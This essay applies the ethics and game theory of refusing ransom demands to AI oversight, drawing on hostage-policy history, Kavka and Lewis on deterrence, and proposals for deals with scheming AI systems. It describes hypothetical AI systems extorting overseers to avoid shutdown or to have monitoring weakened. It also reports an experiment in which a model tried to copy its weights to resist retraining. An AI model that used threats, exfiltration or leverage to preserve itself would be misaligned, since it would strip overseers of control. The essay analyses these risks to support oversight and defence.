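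The most obvious drawback of refusing is the harm from threats that the policy fails to deter, which often falls on people who had no say in it. Finkelstein (2016), in *Reason and Morals in Hostage Negotiations*, notes that the American ban on negotiating with hostage-takers came to cover relatives who tried to contact the kidnappers on their own, often with tragic results. According to Gilbert (2019), in *‘No Concessions’?*, a White House official threatened James Foley's parents while they were trying to get him back from ISIS, although the United States has never prosecuted anyone for paying a ransom. If an AI system used a hospital's schedules as leverage, the patients would be in a similar position.

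Mistakes about warnings are harder to notice. Suppose an institution receives 50 true warnings a year, staff mistake one in ten for threats and ignore them, and each ignored warning causes a loss of 20 on the scale used earlier. The institution then loses 100 a year, as much as it loses when an extortioner carries out one threat.

People who follow firm rules also miss some fair bargains. Commenters on Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* discuss a buyer who turns down an unfair offer and then refuses to consider a better one, so that sellers can't probe for his limit. But a seller may return with a lower price because she really has learned that the goods are worth less. One commenter could not find a rule that would let the buyer accept that offer without letting sellers exploit him.

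Circumstances can also change after the institution adopts the policy. Suppose the engineer discovers a serious fault in the replacement system and decides to postpone the shutdown, and then receives a threat demanding that he postpone it. Postponing would look like giving in, but going ahead to protect the policy would put a faulty system into service. An overseer who always does the opposite of what a threat demands is easy to manipulate, since a competitor who wants the shutdown to go ahead can forge a threat demanding its cancellation. People who have not seen the threat should therefore make this decision and record their reasons.

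### Why some threats still arrive

Some extortioners know about the policy but wrongly expect a particular employee to break it. Others don't believe it, sometimes for good reason. The United States has exchanged prisoners in wartime, and others have paid captors. Gilbert notes that the United States also negotiates when the captor is a state and permits ransoms to captors it has not designated as terrorist organizations. Kidnappers who know about these deals may expect another exception.

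Others, like Laster's "killers", want to do the harm anyway. Gilbert quotes the journalist Joel Simon's view that execution videos were worth far more to ISIS than any ransom, because its recruiters contacted people who reacted approvingly to the videos. Former members of the Colombian guerrilla group FARC told Gilbert that they took some captives for money and others for attention and political concessions. The captives taken for money almost always went home after a payment, while the others were much more likely to die.

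Finally, a system that expects its overseers to delete it whatever it does has nothing to lose, so it might make a threat even if it puts the chance of success at one in a thousand.

Suppose 100 extortioners would threaten a target known to pay. If he is known to refuse, eleven still threaten him: two because they misjudge him, four because they don't believe him, three because they want to do the harm, and two because they have nothing to lose. He loses 100 each time a threat is carried out, or 1,100 in total. He would lose more by paying, because he would give 10 to each of the 100 extortioners and lose another 300 to the three who would do the harm anyway, for a total of 1,300.

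### When the stakes are extreme

The case for refusing looks weakest when the threatened harm is enormous and the demand is small. Suppose extortioners threaten to disable a power grid, causing $10 billion in damage, unless the operator pays $10,000. The harm is a million times the payment, so refusing is better only if fewer than one in a million of the threats a payer would face still arrive, and nobody can predict extortioners well enough to rely on such odds. Paying off 20 such threats would cost $200,000, while refusing would cost $100 million on average if it left even a 1% chance that one extortioner carried out the threat.

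This calculation assumes that paying always prevents the damage. If extortioners disable the grid after 1% of payments, each payment leaves an average loss of $100 million. Refusing is then better if fewer than about 1% of the threats still arrive. When the harm is this large, the size of the demand hardly matters, so the operator should compare how often refusal fails to deter a threat with how often payment fails to prevent the harm.

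The demands made of an overseer are rarely small. Suppose the extortioner still threatens $10 billion in harm but instead demands that a developer weaken its monitoring of a powerful AI system. Suppose also that an accident with the system would cost $2 trillion.

| Demand | Average cost of conceding | When refusing costs less |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 threats still arrive |
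| Weaker monitoring that adds a 0.001% chance of an accident | $20 million | Fewer than 1 in 500 still arrive |
| Weaker monitoring that adds a 0.1% chance | $2 billion | Fewer than 1 in 5 still arrive |
| Weaker monitoring that adds a 1% chance | $20 billion | Even if refusing deters nobody |

The answer depends almost entirely on these chances, which nobody can measure accurately. An executive under threat could choose a low figure out of fear to justify giving in, or a high one out of stubbornness to justify ignoring a real danger. The institution should therefore estimate what its main restrictions are worth before anyone threatens it.

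One concession can also lead to another demand. With the earlier payoffs, the target loses 10 by paying once and 100 if the threat is carried out. If each payment has a 50% chance of bringing another demand of the same size, he will pay twice on average and lose 20. If the chance is 90%, he will pay ten times on average and lose 100, so paying saves him nothing even if refusal deters nobody. Giving an AI system access to a company's computers could easily start a series of demands like this.

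### Proposed exceptions

An institution might promise to refuse unless the threatened harm exceeds some level. This is humane, but extortioners then know how much to threaten. If a developer announces that it will give in only to save more than 1,000 lives, someone who can endanger 100 people has a reason to try to endanger 1,001. Keeping the level secret helps only until extortioners work it out from the developer's past decisions.

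A 1993 model by Lapan and Sandler, which Sandler and Arce summarize, provides a formal argument for such an exception. In the model, a government does not know whether a terrorist group is strong or weak. It does better by surrendering to groups whose first attacks exceed a certain level than by never surrendering, because this spares it further attacks by strong groups. It sometimes regrets surrendering because the group turns out to be weak and to have used up most of its resources on the first attack.

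That argument depends on attacks requiring substantial resources, so that a large one is evidence of strength. But an AI system can threaten a catastrophe as easily as it can threaten to leak an embarrassing email. The developer could demand proof that the system can cause the harm, but then the system might cause some of it as a demonstration.

Another proposal is to yield once and then refuse, but the first payment may invite more demands. In the 1790s, Gilbert recounts, the US Congress sent $1 million to free ships and crews held in Algiers, and pirates from Tripoli then demanded a payment of their own. Pirates from the Barbary Coast of North Africa seized another 700 Americans over the next 20 years. Bueno de Mesquita (2005), in *Conciliation, Counter-Terrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence*, suggests another reason why concessions may be followed by more violence. In his model,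 only moderate terrorists accept a government's concessions, which leaves extremists in control of the group.

Yielding once makes more sense if the institution can quickly remove the weakness that the extortioner exploited. For example, a hospital might keep the old scheduling system running for a week while it installs a backup. But the hospital would still have shown that it gives in when it has no backup, so other institutions without backups might receive more threats.

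Yielding in secret does not fully avoid this problem, because the extortioner knows about the payment and can threaten to reveal it. Secret payments also make other refusals less believable. Gilbert reports that the FBI helped the family of Warren Weinstein, an American held by al-Qaeda, pay a ransom through a Pakistani middleman. Suppose extortioners come to believe that one in ten apparent refusals hides a payment. For the extortioner in the earlier table, a threat is worthwhile even if the chance of being paid is only 5%, so he would threaten even an institution that had never made a secret concession.

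Pretending to comply is more promising. *Negotiating with Terrorists* describes guidelines under which hostage negotiators should gain time and appear to trade while giving nothing away, and may use lies and deception. An engineer could similarly tell an AI system that he had cancelled its shutdown, while his colleagues cut off its email. If this prevented the harm in 60% of cases, the average harm per threat would fall from 100 to 40. Refusing would then be better than yielding as long as fewer than 25% of threats still arrived, rather than fewer than 10%. The extortioner would gain nothing, so the trick would not encourage others.

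Feigning compliance with extortion becomes harder to repeat once extortioners know about it. They may demand a concession that they can check and the overseer can't reverse, or set up the harm to happen automatically unless they stop it. Lying could also make AI systems distrust honest offers, although Redwood Research's honesty proposals would let developers undermine the credibility of deals offered by criminals or foreign adversaries. A developer could allow staff to feign compliance as long as they never do it through a channel reserved for honest statements.

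An overseer should be clear that it will refuse extortion, but it can be vague about what it will do to the extortioner afterward. Some people would leave the refusal itself uncertain, but an extortioner with little to lose will act on even a small chance of being paid. Uncertainty can help a country with nuclear weapons, by contrast, because an enemy may fear even a small chance of retaliation. Giving in to extortion at random, with a probability low enough to make threats unprofitable, is safe only if the overseer knows the extortioner's payoffs.

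### Committing to an act that would be wrong

Even if a no-concession policy prevents more harm than it causes, following it may seem wrong when a small payment would save many lives. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) examines a similar problem, imagining a nation that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Retaliation after an attack would kill millions of innocent people and save nobody, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

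Kavka assumes that when a disaster involving serious injustice is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences, provided there is at most a small risk of committing an inherently evil act. He derives three paradoxes:

- It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. The intention itself prevents the attack, and if it succeeds, nobody has to act on it.
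- A rational and good person cannot form that intention, because he knows he would have conclusive reasons not to act on it.
- It can therefore be right for a good person to try to make himself worse, so that he becomes willing to retaliate.

An overseer who refuses to pay is in a different moral position from a nation that retaliates, because the extortioner does the killing. Someone who thinks killing people is much worse than failing to save them will find refusal easier to defend than retaliation. But if the payment is trivial and a thousand patients will die without it, refusing may still be wrong, even if it was right to adopt the policy of refusing. Kavka's assumption seems to support giving in in that case. In his example, a villain will kill a great many hostages unless a good man corrupts himself, and the assumption implies that the man should do so.

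The second paradox is also a practical problem, because an extortioner may doubt that company directors known to be decent people would let patients die. Kavka notes that a defender can make a threat more credible by handing control to people who badly want to punish the offense, or to a machine. A board could likewise give the decision to an unusually hard-hearted officer or to an automatic rule, but it would still be responsible for any resulting deaths because it had arranged not to prevent them.

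In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), David Lewis replies to both Kavka and Gauthier, siding with Kavka against Gauthier's early view of retaliation. He sees no inconsistency in approving of the intention to retaliate and condemning the retaliation, because they are different acts. He describes a person who has formed such an intention as a strange mixture of good and evil, and sees no need for a single verdict on him.

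Lewis also thinks that the paradox has nothing to do with actual nuclear deterrence. It disappears if there is a better way to prevent the harm, or if carrying out the intention would serve some purpose when the time came, for example because the person had staked his reputation on it. Many refusals by overseers would serve such a purpose. Refusing to weaken a system's monitoring keeps people safe from the system and may discourage the next threat. The paradox is hardest to avoid when the demand is trivial, the threatened harm is enormous and nobody else will learn of the response.

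Other people's moral claims can count for or against paying. *Kidnapped* (2017), an article on the ethics of ransoms, argues that a state's duty to protect its citizens from murder gives it an obligation to pay, though other considerations can outweigh it. The article doesn't consider the risk of encouraging more kidnappings enough to outweigh that obligation, but finds it a stronger objection that the state becomes complicit in the injustices its ransom funds. It concludes that paying is wrong unless the state can offset its contribution to them.

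The World Economic Forum's *Should governments ever pay ransoms?* (2014) gives more weight to the number of lives lost. It estimates that governments and others had paid kidnappers $125 million over six years, and argues that the money armed more militants, who killed people other than the hostages being ransomed. On this view, paying ransoms probably leads to more deaths than it prevents.

The complicity argument is stronger against giving an AI system access or freedom from monitoring than against paying money. A state that pays a ransom might offset the harm by spending more to protect people from the group it paid, but a developer that has lost control of a system may have no way to offset the harm.

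Defenders of refusal could argue that everyone would accept the policy if they did not know who would be harmed. This argument works if everyone runs about the same risk, but patients who depend on an AI scheduling system run a much higher risk than the public. A developer that intends to refuse on their behalf should first reduce that extra risk, for instance by paying for a backup.

### Removing the leverage

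A backup also makes refusing easier. If it reduces the harm from a carried-out threat from 100 to 5, refusing costs less than paying 10 even after the threat has arrived. The target then needs no precommitment, and Kavka's paradoxes don't arise. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) models organizations that decide how much to invest in backups and whether to pay if attacked. It also examines how far backups across a whole industry could deter attackers.

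*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that a potential target could accumulate resources that are useless to an extortioner, such as knowledge instead of money. Another option is to make threats more expensive to carry out. Suppose Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and threatens to press a button that would cost her $500 and him $10,000. Her threat is worth making only if the chance that he will pay is better than one in three. Now suppose Bob gets a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money at a cost to him of $1,000, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would then cost Alice $2,500, so she needs better than a 70% chance that he will pay. If she presses her button anyway, Bob loses $11,000 instead of $10,000.

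Deterrence works only if the extortioner has something to lose. An overseer can't deter a system by threatening to delete it if the system already expects to be deleted.

### Offering a legitimate bargain

Developers could give such a system something to lose. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025), in *Making deals with early schemers*, propose paying AI systems that secretly work against their developers but have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system can expect to be replaced by more capable successors that may not share its goals. In return for payment, it could reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, or report security flaws. The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the system's interests, and most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check whether the system had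 kept the deal.

The proposal would reduce the incentive to threaten, though it isn't mainly about extortion. The extortioner in the earlier table gains 20 from a successful threat and loses 1 if the target refuses. If any threat also forfeited a payment worth 20, the extortioner would gain nothing by threatening even a target certain to give in. But a system that saw only a 50% chance of receiving the payment would need a promise worth 40. Stastny and colleagues consider credibility the main obstacle, though they are tentatively optimistic that developers can overcome it.

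*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* identifies other obstacles to deals. The developer may lack the authority to offer what the system wants. It can check a reported security flaw at once, but it cannot immediately verify some promises, such as a promise never to threaten anyone. If AI progress is very fast, deals could also be useful only briefly, because a system may go from easy to control to too powerful to buy off.

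Developers have to offer a system more in a deal when it is more powerful. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers a system that wants only to maximize the expected number of paperclips and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. Its developers would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources to keep it from rebelling, and it might use those resources to seize the rest. This is not extortion by the counterfactual test, because the system would try to take over for its own purposes. But offering more to systems that can do more harm gives them a reason to become more dangerous, as paying ransoms does.

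Smaller offers may have small effects. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* roughly estimates that setting aside 10% of an AI company's equity for such payments might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about 1% of its current level, or roughly 0.1 percentage points.

A legal system could also give AI systems something to lose. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities, called A-corps, through which AI systems could hold resources and trade. An A-corp that misbehaved could have its assets confiscated or be dissolved. A hostile system could use the assets to prepare for a takeover, but *How to Count AIs* argues that such a system would want resources anyway and would otherwise acquire them less visibly.

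Sekatskaya's *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, arguing that control itself is a form of coercion. She writes that telling a system to adopt its developers' values or be destroyed gives it a reason to pretend. She cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus faced training that conflicted with its values. In one setting, it tried to copy its weights out of the developer's reach 35% to 80% of the time, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about the new training. She proposes replacing one-sided control with a social contract between humans and AI systems.

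The experiment is evidence that a system may resist retraining, but it doesn't establish that a system would keep its side of a contract. A contract that took away the overseers' power to shut a system down would give up in advance what an extortioner might demand. An overseer can offer a hearing, payment or a delay without giving up that power, as long as the system gets nothing extra by making a threat.
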